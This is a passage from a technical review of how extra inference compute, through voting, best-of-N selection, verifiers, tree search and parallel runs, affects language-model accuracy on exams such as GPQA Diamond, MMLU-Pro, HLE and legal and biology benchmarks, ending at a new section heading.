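Shorter answers are more accurate for some reasoning models and less accurate for others. On the harder problems, Qwen3-32B was right 45% of the time when it wrote a long chain of thought and 22% when it wrote a short one. DeepSeek-R1 was right 48% of the time with a long chain and 61% with a short one. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to how developers trained the models. The token limit may also have affected the results for Qwen3-235B-Instruct. Its attempts averaged about 4,500 tokens and the limit was 5,000, so some of the long ones probably hit the limit before reaching an answer.

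First finish also saves less compute than it appears to, and its main benefit is a faster answer. With GPT-OSS-120B, Agarwal and colleagues list 5,900 tokens per question, compared with 32,000 for the full vote. But the method took 3,000 tokens of waiting time on average, and eight attempts running in parallel for that long would generate about 24,000 tokens. The listed total seems to leave out the attempts it abandoned.

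### What a perfect selector would add

A Microsoft study from 2025 is sometimes hard to compare with the others because it uses "best-of-n" to mean selection with the answer key. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, ran nine models five times each on GPQA Diamond. What they call best-of-5 is coverage in the terms used here:

| Model | Average of five attempts | Coverage with five attempts |
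|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 77.7% | 87.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.8% | 90.9% |
| o1 | 76.7% | 90.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.0% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 2 Flash Thinking | 72.0% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 62.8% | 75.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.9% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o | 48.1% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.7% | 74.7% |

GPT-4o's coverage was 3.5 points below the average score of o3-mini, the best reasoning model. Balachandran and colleagues conclude that training a non-reasoning model to recognise its own good answers could bring it close to the reasoning models of the time.

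Guessing makes that conclusion doubtful. Suppose GPT-4o knew the answer to 31% of the questions and guessed blindly among the four options on the rest. It would average 48%, which matches its actual score, and would get about 84% of the questions right at least once in five attempts. The actual figure was 74%, so the extra right answers needn't reflect hidden knowledge. Balachandran and colleagues' results on free-answer maths problems fit this explanation, because the gap between the two kinds of model was much larger there.

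They also tested revision on AIME 2025 and on route-planning problems, where it sometimes worked very well. With o1, repeated revision gained more than independent attempts did. Revision did poorly in the other two studies, but the critic in this experiment knew the correct answer. It gave feedback without revealing that answer, and asked for another attempt only when the last one was wrong. In the Göttingen study, the model had to find its own mistakes and could change a right answer to a wrong one. Feedback from a critic that knows the answer would be even more misleading on a four-option exam, since a model told "wrong" three times has only one option left.

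Choosing a less efficient model can waste a lot of compute. In the same study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o1 scored within about a point of each other on GPQA Diamond, but Claude used three times as many tokens as o3-mini, which used twice as many as o1. Six attempts by o1 would have used about as many tokens as one by Claude.

### Fitting the compute to the question

In 2024, Charlie Snell, Jaehoon Lee and colleagues argued for choosing the method according to the question's difficulty. In their summary of this work, Agarwal and colleagues report that working briefly on easy questions and more deeply on hard ones improved accuracy more than a larger model alone. This argument for inference compute was influential, but it came before reasoning models were widely available. The plateau that Wang and colleagues found and the weak results for Llama 8B are both evidence against a broad version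 of it.

Difficulty still affects how much extra compute is worth. Wunderlich and colleagues had Llama 70B answer each question 20 times and called a question easy if it was right more than 75% of the time, and hard if it was right less than 25% of the time. They then averaged the scores of all their methods within each range of budgets:

| Budget, relative to one answer | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
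| One answer | 94.4% | 53.0% | 8.4% |
| 1 to 5 times | 95.6% | 58.6% | 13.6% |
| 5 to 10 times | 95.4% | 60.4% | 14.7% |
| 10 to 15 times | 96.0% | 62.1% | 14.2% |
| 15 to 20 times | 96.6% | 61.5% | 17.4% |

Scores on medium and hard questions each rose by about 9 points, and more than half of that gain came within the first fivefold increase in compute. Scores on easy questions had little room to rise. The score on hard questions more than doubled, but the model still got over 80% of them wrong at the largest budget. Because the table combines all the methods, it can't show whether merging produced correct answers to hard questions where voting failed.

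If half of an exam's questions were easy, giving those one attempt each and the rest 20 times as much compute would cut the average compute per question from 20 times that of one attempt to 10.5 times. Based on the figures in the table, this would lower the overall score by only about 1 point. Nobody knows in advance which questions are easy, but early stopping achieves much of the same reduction.

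Agarwal and colleagues found that, with plenty of compute, the full vote was the best method on both easy and hard problems for every type of model they tested. The Göttingen result concerns how much compute to spend, and both findings can be true if hard questions need more votes.

### What to use at each budget

The budgets below are multiples of the cost of one answer from the same model:

| Budget | Non-reasoning model | Reasoning model |
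|---|---|---|
| Small, up to 3 | Vote over 3 samples | One answer, or a vote over 3 |
| Medium, about 5 | 3 proposers and 2 layers, or a vote over 5 | Vote over 5 |
| Large, 20 or more | Switch to a reasoning model if possible | Vote, stopping early when samples agree |

With a small compute budget, using a better model usually helps most. After that, voting needs at least three samples, because two either agree or tie, and breaking ties at random gives the same average accuracy as a single attempt. Wunderlich and colleagues also recommend voting for budgets of up to three calls, since even their smallest efficient mixture takes four. For reasoning models that benefit from long chains of thought, Agarwal and colleagues recommend using a small budget for one complete answer.

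The case for mixture-of-agents is strongest at a medium compute budget with a non-reasoning model. Three proposers and one aggregator gained 5.8 points, compared with 7.1 for the largest mixture, using roughly a fifth of the compute. Given the *PACE* result, anyone planning to rely on mixture-of-agents should first compare it with voting, using a few hundred of their own questions.

At a large budget, the extra layers add little accuracy for the compute they use. Going from 4 calls to 16 added 1.3 percentage points. Switching to a reasoning model of similar size should gain more, and extra votes are then the safest use of the remaining compute. The evidence is mixed on whether to have the model think longer in a single attempt instead. *Does Thinking More Always Help?* reports up to 20% higher accuracy from voting over parallel samples than from extending one chain of thought at the same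 budget. In *PACE*, longer thinking did about as well as voting.

Best-of-N is missing from the table because none of these studies tested it with a strong independent verifier at a matched budget. It led the 100-question HLE comparison, but it is unclear how it selected its answers there. With a verifier better than the solver, it could beat voting at a medium or large budget.

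## In which subjects does the extra compute pay?

Extra attempts tend to help more in maths and physics than in history, where a question can depend on a single fact. This difference has three possible causes, each with a different remedy. The model may not know the fact, and more attempts won't supply it. A history answer may have few steps to check, whereas a physics derivation has units and arithmetic that can expose an error. Or the verifier may have been trained on another subject and judge history answers poorly.

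### Facts the model doesn't have

Suppose a model has to give the birthday of an obscure chemist but has no information about it. Each sample has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and so does the winner of a vote over 1,000 samples. Coverage, the chance that at least one sample is right, would reach 94%, but the model could not pick out the correct answer.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) make this argument in general terms in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They consider "arbitrary facts", which nobody can work out from the question or from general patterns. Extra compute only processes what a fixed model already contains, so it can't add information about the right answer. This limits voting, merging and tree search as much as longer thinking, if one model performs every step. A verifier, a second proposer or a search engine can still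 help if it has information that the first model lacks.

The limit also doesn't apply to facts the model recalls inconsistently, because a vote can still select the right answer if it is the model's most probable one.

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, without search. Longer thinking barely changed accuracy for most models. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens on its higher settings, but its scores stayed almost the same. On FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort but nothing more at high effort.

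Wrong answers often became more common as models thought for longer, although the prompt told most of them to answer only when they were sure. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-oss-20b's share of wrong answers rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Grok-3 mini's share fell by 4.4 points, but 93% of the eliminated errors became refusals, not right answers. Guessing instead of declining wouldn't lower a model's main score on GPQA, MMLU-Pro or HLE.

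Few exam questions depend on a fact as arbitrary as a birthday. A biology or law question usually describes a situation and lists options, and a model can rule out some of them by reasoning. The information limit should therefore affect only some exam questions, and a larger share in some subjects than in others.

### Physics, chemistry and biology on GPQA Diamond

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, compares one attempt with a vote over 64 samples in each GPQA Diamond subject. The models are history now, but few sources break the effect of voting down in this way:

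| Subject | GPT-4o, one attempt | GPT-4o, vote | o1-preview, one attempt | o1-preview, vote | o1, one attempt | o1, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 68.6% | 89.4% | 89.5% | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 43.0% | 59.9% | 60.2% | 64.7% | 65.6% |
| Biology | 61.6% | 63.2% | 65.9% | 73.7% | 69.2% | 68.4% |

The voting scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 86 physics, 93 chemistry and 19 biology questions. GPT-4o's gain in physics is therefore about eight questions. o1-preview's gain of 7.8 points in biology is similar in percentage points but amounts to only one or two questions.

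For o1, voting changed the score by about one question or less in every subject. In physics, it had little room to improve. In chemistry, it got a third of the questions wrong, yet voting over 64 samples per question hardly helped, so its most common answer to most of those questions must have been wrong. The scores don't show whether it lacked the facts or kept making the same reasoning mistake.

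OpenAI's overall score of 78.3% for o1-preview with voting seems to be wrong, because the three subject scores combine to 74.2%. The subject scores for o1 combine to 78.3%, though OpenAI lists its overall score as 78.0%. Going by the subject scores, voting added about one point for each model.

*Claude's extended thinking* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a trained scoring model, reached 84.8% on GPQA and 96.5% on its physics questions. This used the compute of 256 samples, each with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking. The scoring model did better than majority voting and kept raising accuracy after voting levelled off.

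If the exam was GPQA Diamond, those percentages correspond to 168 correct answers out of 198 overall and 83 out of 86 in physics, which leaves 85 out of 112 (76%) in chemistry and biology combined. These two subjects stayed about 20 points behind physics even with 256 samples and a trained selector.

With current models, GPQA Diamond is too nearly exhausted to show differences like these between subjects.

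### A maths verifier in fourteen subjects

Most process reward models are trained on maths, partly because labels are expensive. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) calls it infeasible to have people label individual steps across many kinds of task. Developers can either use a maths verifier on other subjects or find a cheaper source of labels.

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B write solutions to about 150 questions from each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects. They then compared a plain vote over 16 solutions with a vote that weighted each solution by its lowest step score from a process reward model. They tested two reward models, Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained only on maths, and VersaPRM, which had further training on all 14 subjects.

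| Subject | Plain vote | Gain with maths verifier | Gain with VersaPRM | Net share of the vote's errors that VersaPRM removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 35.9% | 0.35 | 7.9 | 12% |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | 2.0 | 7.5 | 18% |
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 4.8 | 6.5 | 17% |
| Physics | 58.5% | 2.9 | 6.3 | 15% |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.3 | 4.6 | 19% |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | 0.3 | 4.3 | 8% |
| Engineering | 51.7% | 1.5 | 3.6 | 7% |
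| Other | 55.5% | 0.5 | 3.5 | 8% |
| Business | 61.3% | 1.7 | 3.2 | 8% |
| Psychology | 61.6% | 0.7 | 2.9 | 8% |
| Computer science | 55.8% | 0.3 | 2.8 | 6% |
| Economics | 62.0% | 0.5 | 2.3 | 6% |
| Health | 63.4% | 0.1 | 2.1 | 6% |
| History | 49.2% | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3% |

(The paper's abstract credits the maths verifier with a gain of 1.3 points in law, but in the detailed results that figure belongs to a different maths verifier, Math-Shepherd.)

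The maths verifier helped most in maths, then in physics and chemistry, where solutions often contain calculations. In law, history and philosophy, its gains were half a question or less. This could be because arguments in those subjects are hard to check, or only because the verifier was never trained on any.

VersaPRM's results help to separate the two explanations. Further training of the verifier raised the gain in law from 0.35 points to 7.9, so legal reasoning does offer something to check, and a large part of the problem was the verifier's training. In history the gain stayed small, which fits the idea that many history questions depend on a missing fact.

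A shortage of training data might also explain history's small gain. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which reused the same data, reports only 81 training questions in history, compared with 500 in law. But the amount of training data can't explain the whole pattern, because gains were also small in economics, with 500 questions, and health, with 456, while philosophy gained 4.3 points with 199.

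Law has the largest gain partly because the vote got so many law questions wrong. VersaPRM removed a larger share of the vote's errors in biology, chemistry, maths and physics than in law. The samples are also small, so the order of subjects with similar gains means little. The gain in law is 11 or 12 questions out of 145, and the gain in history is about two out of 150. Across all the subjects, VersaPRM gained 4.1 points, or more than 80 questions, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

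### How VersaPRM got its labels

Zeng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write 16 solutions to each of 5,750 MMLU-Pro questions that weren't in the test. They then gave a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, the right answers and definitions of good and bad steps, and had it find the first bad step in each solution. They counted every earlier step as correct and discarded every later one. This produced 84,098 labelled solutions, of which 44% had no bad step.

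The labels are noisy. When the researchers manually checked solutions to 30 questions, they agreed with 83% of the "all correct" labels and 70% of the "contains an error" labels. Agreement on the first group fell from 83% to 7% when they removed both the definitions and the right answer. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes, but it suggests that the larger model couldn't judge these solutions reliably on its own. The answer key supplied some of what the model lacked, and VersaPRM learned part of that in training.

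VersaPRM may have become better at judging legal arguments, or it may have picked up legal facts and the habits of one exam's question writers. As a control, Zeng and colleagues trained one verifier on the maths questions alone and another on an equally large random mix of subjects. Both training sets used the MMLU-Pro format, but the mixed version did better outside maths and slightly better in maths too. Format therefore can't be the whole explanation, though learned facts could still account for the gain.

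A verifier's background knowledge also seems to matter. A version of VersaPRM built on a Qwen model specialised for maths did worse than the Llama version after the same multi-subject training. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the Qwen model's weaker general knowledge.

### Selection and search with the same verifiers

Best-of-N depends more on the verifier than a weighted vote does, and the maths verifiers did worse with it. They did not beat a plain vote in the sciences closest to maths or in the remaining subjects. VersaPRM beat the plain vote in both groups and in maths.

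Across all subjects combined, Monte Carlo tree search beat beam search, and both beat plain voting. Both searches did better with VersaPRM than with a maths verifier, and the results for individual subjects generally follow the same pattern. Unlike in standard Monte Carlo tree search, each node here keeps the best score found below it instead of the average, so a single overrated solution can keep drawing the search back to the same branch.

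These results are more favourable to tree search than those of Cinquin and colleagues, who found no clear gain over best-of-8. The baseline may explain the difference, since a plain vote is easier to beat than best-of-N with the same verifier.

Zeng and colleagues also tried VersaPRM on DeepSeek-R1, with 16 samples for each law question. A vote weighted by VersaPRM did slightly better than a plain vote and better than one weighted by a maths verifier. They conclude that large reasoning models can still benefit from process reward models. The test gives that conclusion little support, because it covers only one subject and about 145 questions, and they call the gain slight.

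### Which kinds of verifier hold up across subjects

VersaPRM scores every step and outputs only numbers. Lee and colleagues tested whether either choice works well outside maths. They trained four verifiers from the same 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Two output only numbers, one scoring the whole solution and the other scoring each step. The other two are divided the same way but write a critique before giving a verdict. Their score is the probability they assign to "Yes" as the final verdict, averaged over ten critiques.

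These are their overall MMLU-Pro results, with each verifier choosing the best of 16 solutions:

| Model answering | One attempt | Vote over 16 | Number, whole solution | Number, each step | Critique, whole solution | Critique, each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 40.4% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3% | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
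| Gemma-2-9B | 52.4% | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.9% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |

Critiques of whole solutions worked best with every model, and Lee and colleagues report gains from them in all 14 subjects. Scoring each step brought no advantage. In maths, with human labels, the team had found the usual result that step scores beat whole-solution scores when the verifier outputs only a number. So step scoring's advantage seems to depend on conditions that maths meets and most other subjects don't.

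The gains over voting are large but should be discounted somewhat. The verifier comes from a reasoning model larger than four of the five models it judged, so it can add its own knowledge. Someone with access to that model could also have it answer the questions directly. With Llama-3.1-70B, the best verifier's lead over voting shrank to 4 points, and the number-only verifiers barely beat voting.

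Critiques also take far more compute. On the team's hardware, critiquing a whole solution took 0.0571 seconds, compared with 0.0005 seconds for outputting only a number. With 16 solutions and ten critiques of each, the system writes 160 critiques per question, so it uses much more compute than the vote over 16 solutions it is compared with.

Other evidence also favours critiques outside the subject the verifier was trained on. Liu and colleagues compare two verifiers built on the same model and trained on a subject other than physics. Each chose among 32 answers to GPQA physics questions. Accuracy was about 64% with the verifier that gave only a number and 73% with the one that wrote critiques.

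Lee and colleagues tested their MMLU-Pro verifiers on other exams without retraining them. Critiques of whole solutions did best on GPQA Diamond. On MedQA, a medical exam, and LEXam, a set of law exam questions, both kinds of critique clearly beat both kinds of numerical score. But the medical and legal results use only two of the five answering models, because the other three did worse than random guessing. A 70-billion-parameter model should beat guessing on a medical exam, so the cause may be a technical fault.

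### Why scoring each step fails outside maths

A step-by-step verifier is more likely to wrongly reject at least one step when a solution is long. If it rejects 5% of correct steps, it will reject at least one step in 19% of correct four-step solutions and 64% of correct twenty-step ones. If the solution's score is its lowest step score, one wrongly rejected step gives the whole solution a low score.

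Lee and colleagues also prove a result about length. Suppose each step's error has an average variance of at least σ², errors are related only between steps at most k apart, and their covariance is never below −ρ. The expected squared error in the logarithm of the combined score is then at least

(σ² − 2kρ) × T,

where T is the number of steps. For a verifier that scores the whole solution, they prove a limit that doesn't depend on T.

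The proof is weaker support than it appears. It concerns step scores multiplied together, while the main experiments used the lowest step score. It also assumes that the variance of the whole-solution verifiers' error has a fixed limit, which means it assumes much of the contrast between the two kinds of verifier. The experiments are still consistent with the proof, since the step verifiers' judgements got worse relative to those of the whole-solution verifiers as solutions became longer.

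Some solutions also recover from a mistake. In one set of human-labelled maths solutions, 15.3% contained a wrong step but reached the right answer. Step verifiers did especially badly on these because they are trained to treat everything after the first error as wrong. This weakness should matter more for reasoning models, which often correct themselves. On a multiple-choice exam, however, a right answer after a wrong step can also be a lucky guess. A verifier that rejects such an answer may judge the reasoning correctly but lower the exam score.

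Wrong labels are another problem. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels in the maths data, the step verifier that outputs only a number got much worse. VersaPRM may have the same problem, since Zeng and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of its labels are wrong.

The training data for the verifier that critiques each step was also skewed towards short solutions. Lee and colleagues had another model write the example critiques and kept only those whose verdicts matched the labels. A step-by-step critique had to match at every step up to the first error, rather than once for the whole solution. Only 28% of solutions passed this filter, and only 13.5% in engineering, where solutions are long. Across subjects, the more the filter had distorted the lengths, the less the verifier gained over voting (a correlation of −0.63). But loosening the filter so that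 45.5% of solutions passed raised accuracy by only about half a point, so the filter can't be the main cause.

### Law outside MMLU-Pro

VersaPRM's most striking result was in law, so other law exams are a good test of it. Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè (2025) ran it on five such exams in *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks*. They compared voting, best-of-N and a tree search that runs several separate beam searches, with up to 16 samples from three Llama models.

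Most of the gain disappeared. With Llama-3.1-8B, the model Zeng and colleagues used, best-of-16 with VersaPRM beat voting by an average of 0.16% in relative terms. With the 3B and 70B models, the gains were 2.9% and 1.6%. This suggests that some of the 7.9 points came from training on questions from the same exam. The two results don't directly contradict each other, though, because best-of-N is a harsher test than a weighted vote and the exams are different.

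Romano and colleagues work at Thomson Reuters, which trained its own verifiers on legal material from the United States and Britain. The 8-billion-parameter version had little advantage over general verifiers, but the 70-billion-parameter version did better on many of the exams. Here are the relative changes from voting when Llama-3.1-70B answered the questions:

| Exam | Options | Best-of-16, large legal verifier | Tree search, large maths verifier |
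|---|---|---|---|
| COLIEE Task 4 | 2 | −1.4% | −2.7% |
| US bar exam | 4 | +0.6% | −4.8% |
| LEXam | 4 | −1.3% | −0.5% |
| SuperGPQA, law | 8 | −2.1% | −4.7% |
| LEXam-32 | 32 | +10.2% | +12.4% |

(The tree search figure for the bar exam follows from the average that the paper gives for all five.)

Best-of-16 gained 1.2% on average, but without LEXam-32 it lost about 1%. Accuracy on LEXam-32 was only around 20%, so the relative gain of 12.4% on that exam is about two percentage points.

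Romano and colleagues conclude that voting works poorly when there are many possible answers. That seems to conflict with the results on maths competitions, where voting did well because wrong answers could be spread over hundreds of values. The model's accuracy may explain the difference. When a model is right about one time in five, the right answer gets only about three of 16 votes, so a wrong answer can easily tie with it or beat it by chance. Taking more samples might have improved voting as much as using a verifier did.

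They also describe the three methods as similar in compute, which is doubtful. Their estimate assumes that the answering model reprocesses its whole text for every new token, but ordinary systems avoid this by storing earlier results. With that storage, a 70-billion-parameter verifier needs almost nine times as many operations to read a solution as an 8-billion-parameter model needs to write it. For the same number of operations, voting could have used well over 100 samples from the small model instead of 16.

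### Biology with tools

Biology gained little from voting on GPQA Diamond but had one of the largest gains in a different setting. Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues (2024), in *Aviary*, gave models tools and had them answer two sets of multiple-choice biology questions. SeqQA covers DNA sequences, with questions such as how many fragments an enzyme will cut one into, and the tools include software for manipulating DNA. LitQA2 covers findings in research papers, and the tools search a collection of papers.

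Voting over 32 attempts added about 20 percentage points on both sets. On SeqQA, a model without tools gained only about 10 points and started from a much lower score. Most of the improvement came within the first four attempts. A trained version of Llama-3.1-8B reached 86% on SeqQA with 32 attempts and 89% with 945.

The tools remove the limit that Zhao and colleagues describe, because each attempt can bring in information that the model didn't have. An agent that finds the right paper doesn't need to remember the result. The attempts also vary more, since one may search with poor keywords while the next finds the right passage. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that this extra randomness is why voting helped agents more than it helped models without tools.

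Part of the gain comes from the scoring method. An attempt that ended in "unsure" or ran out of steps counted as a failure on its own but was left out of the vote. If an agent is right 50% of the time, wrong 20% and gives no answer 30%, a single attempt scores 50%, but right answers outnumber wrong ones by five to two in the vote. The tests are also small, with about 140 SeqQA questions and 49 from LitQA2.

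At the prices of the time, one SeqQA attempt cost $0.00066 with the trained Llama model and $0.07 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet using the same tools. A vote over 100 Llama attempts therefore cost about as much as one Claude attempt and was more accurate.

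## Do the methods still help models that already reason at length?

A reasoning model already does some of what the four methods do. Within one chain of thought, it can try an approach, check the result and return to an earlier step if it finds a contradiction. Extra samples therefore help only when this search fails to reach the right answer.

### Search inside one chain of thought

Suppose a question has several possible approaches, each with a 30% chance of leading to the right answer. A model that picks one and answers immediately scores 30%. A reasoning model might try up to four in a single chain of thought, stopping at the first result that passes its own check. With a perfect check it would score 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%. If the check accepts every right answer but also 30% of the wrong ones, each try has a 30% chance of ending in an accepted right answer and a 21% chance of ending in an accepted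 wrong one. Four tries then succeed

0.3 × (1 − 0.49⁴) / 0.51 = 55%

of the time. This is the formula for best-of-N with an imperfect verifier, except that the model is its own verifier and all the samples are in one text. It has the same kind of ceiling, 59% in this case, however long the model continues.

Real models seem to check themselves imperfectly. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a 2025 review that xAI paid for but didn't edit, found that Grok 4 tended to catch some but not all of its own mistakes.

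The attempts within a chain of thought also aren't independent, because the model writes each one after reading all the earlier ones. If it misreads the question early on, the misreading can survive every later check. A new sample starts without the earlier text, so a vote over parallel samples can still correct an occasional misreading, though not one that the model makes nearly every time.

### Millions of tokens on HLE

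The UK AI Security Institute's June 2026 study is the most detailed test of how extra compute affects recent reasoning models on HLE. McFadyen and colleagues ran three Anthropic models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on 100 questions, without tools. They excluded multiple-choice questions because a model that can keep submitting answers could try each option. Each model call could use up to 16,000 reasoning tokens, the point where HLE accuracy had peaked in earlier tests, so the extra compute went into more calls instead of longer ones.

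Each model made ten runs per question. After every submission, the program prompted it to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. In five runs, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved, while in the other five it received oracle feedback and the run ended once it answered correctly. When a run's text passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. A run also ended when it reached 5 million tokens, or when a separate model judged three or more consecutive submissions to be the same answer.

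| | No feedback | Oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First submission right | about 24% | about 24% |
| Any submission right | about 33% | about 50% |
| Gain from later submissions | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| Gain from raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million | 8.3 points | 15.5 points |

(The first two rows follow from the gains and the ratios that the study gives.)

The gains in the last two rows overlap and shouldn't be added together. Both are measured to the same final score, one from the first submission and the other from the model's score after 64,000 tokens. The gains also varied a lot between models.

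The models rarely came close to the limit of 5 million tokens. Without feedback, 98% of the HLE runs ended because the model was repeating itself, and only 2% reached the limit. Five of the six models had almost stopped improving before the limit, while Opus 4.6 was still improving. The usual test budget leaves some of these models' ability unused, but extra tokens seem to stop helping well before 5 million.

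The final scores are closer to coverage than to accuracy, because a run counted as right if any of its submissions was right. A model that submitted six different answers got credit if the third was correct, even if it later abandoned that answer. A user without the answer key wouldn't know to pick the third. Oracle feedback also helps by ruling answers out. If the answer is a small whole number, a model that gets enough "wrong" verdicts can reach it by elimination, even when the question isn't multiple choice. The models needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of the gain on HLE, and most of these were short attempts, so some of the 25 points may have come from elimination.

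McFadyen and colleagues checked how much this generous scoring mattered by rescoring the no-feedback runs on only their first or last submission. Success rates fell on most of the five exams they tested, and fell most on HealthBench, a medical exam where models often found a good answer and then moved away from it. Rates didn't fall on a set of software tasks, where models kept their correct answers. The team reports that its main conclusions about longer and parallel runs held under all three scoring rules. It gives no figures for this check, so it is unclear how much of the 9.3-point gain on HLE would remain if only the last answer counted. In a small pilot, a model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some exams.

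### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also asked whether it is better to give one run the whole token limit or to split it among ten independent runs. A question counted as solved if any run submitted a right answer at any point:

| Exam | Total limit | One run | Ten runs with a tenth of the limit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 5 million tokens | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 10 million tokens | 50.1% | 78.4% |
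| FrontierMath | 10 million tokens | 62.5% | 65.3% |

On HLE, ten short runs overtook a single long run once the total limit passed about 219,000 tokens, or 22,000 per run, and went on to lead by a wide margin. Both had the same total limit, but the ten runs together probably used more tokens, since most single runs stopped early. Early stopping is also a reason to restart, because a model that has begun to repeat itself won't make use of a larger limit, while a fresh run may take another direction.

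The 60.6% is coverage, and half of the runs in the pool had oracle feedback, so a voting or best-of-N system couldn't expect to reach it. Grading errors don't seem to have inflated the figure. When two stronger models regraded a sample of the HLE submissions, their grades showed that the original grader had accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers. It had rejected 22 of 184 right ones, so it was slightly too strict.

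Parallel runs appear to help even more on HealthBench, but part of that gain is probably noise. Doctors wrote a scoring guide for each question, and a model grades the answers against it. McFadyen and colleagues set the pass mark at the median score, 0.38, so about half of single runs pass by design. The grader's errors have a standard deviation of 0.24. The team argues that these errors cancel because they are as often too high as too low. They do cancel in an average, but not when a question counts as a success if any one of ten runs passes. An error that lifts a poor answer over the mark creates a success, while an error that pushes a good answer below it often makes no difference because another run may pass.

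Raising the token limit from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points on HealthBench. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems for which the models could use Python, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points. Splitting the larger limit among ten runs barely helped, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long run. The test had only 12 problems, so each is worth about 8 points, and the average difference between one run and ten is a third of a problem. Still, the contrast with HLE makes sense, because a long computation needs most of the budget in one run, while an HLE question often depends on one idea that a fresh attempt may happen to find.

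On all five exams, the newer models tended to gain less from parallel runs. On HLE, the newer model gained less in 11 of the 15 pairs. With six models, a trend at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The other four exams used the same six models, so they add less support than four independent tests would.

### Google's Deep Think

Several companies sell a mode that runs attempts in parallel and returns a single answer. Of these, Google's Deep Think has the most published scores. Its developers, quoted in TechRepublic's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Is Google's Most Advanced AI Model to Date*, describe it as generating many ideas at once and "even revising or combining different ideas over time". This sounds most like mixture-of-agents with several layers. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, attributes the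 next version's results to exploring several hypotheses in parallel. Neither description gives the number of attempts or the rule for combining them.

| Version | Exam | Ordinary model | Deep Think | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | HLE | 21.6% | 34.8% | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 | HLE | 37.5% | 41.0% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 | GPQA Diamond | 91.9% | 93.8% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 | HLE | 44.4% | 48.4% | 4.0 |

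The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives the ordinary scores for Gemini 2.5 and 3. BusinessGhana's *Google rolls out Gemini Deep Think AI* reports the 34.8%, and Neowin's *Gemini 3 Deep Think mode delivers state-of-the-art performance for Gemini Ultra subscribers* reports the 93.8%. The HLE scores are without tools, though this is an inference for one of them.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* states that the February 2026 version of Deep Think runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but compares it with the older Gemini 3 Pro, a difference of 10.9 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 44.4% on an online leaderboard for the exam that Phan and colleagues created, so the gain over the model Deep Think runs on is 4.0 points. The leaderboard doesn't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had tools, but it probably didn't, because Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 45.8% with them.

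These figures measure accuracy rather than coverage. According to Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), Gemini scores count a single try unless noted otherwise, so Deep Think has to settle on one answer however many attempts it makes internally. But the gains don't isolate the effect of running attempts in parallel, since Neowin reports that Deep Think uses new technologies as well as more compute. A fair test would compare Deep Think with a vote over ordinary Gemini samples at the same token count, which requires knowing how many tokens Deep Think uses. Such details are often missing. When McFadyen and colleagues reviewed published test results for their benchmarks, they found no token limit in 42 of 61 sources, including Google's for Deep Think on HLE.

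Deep Think's lead is much larger on olympiad problems. Google DeepMind reports that it scored 81.5% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), compared with 14.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, and led by 11 to 13 points on the physics and chemistry olympiads. The baseline is again the older model. GPT-5.2 scored 71.4% on the same maths problems in its ordinary thinking mode, so a strong reasoning model can do well on them without Deep Think. On MMMU-Pro, an exam with images, Deep Think led Gemini 3 Pro by only half a point.

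Tools change HLE scores at least as much as the mode does. With search and code, Gemini 3 Pro gained 8 points, GPT-5.2 gained 11 and Opus 4.6 gained 13. Deep Think gained only 5, and its score with tools (53.4%) was about the same as Opus 4.6's (53.1%).

### Grok Heavy, OpenAI's Pro models and Kimi

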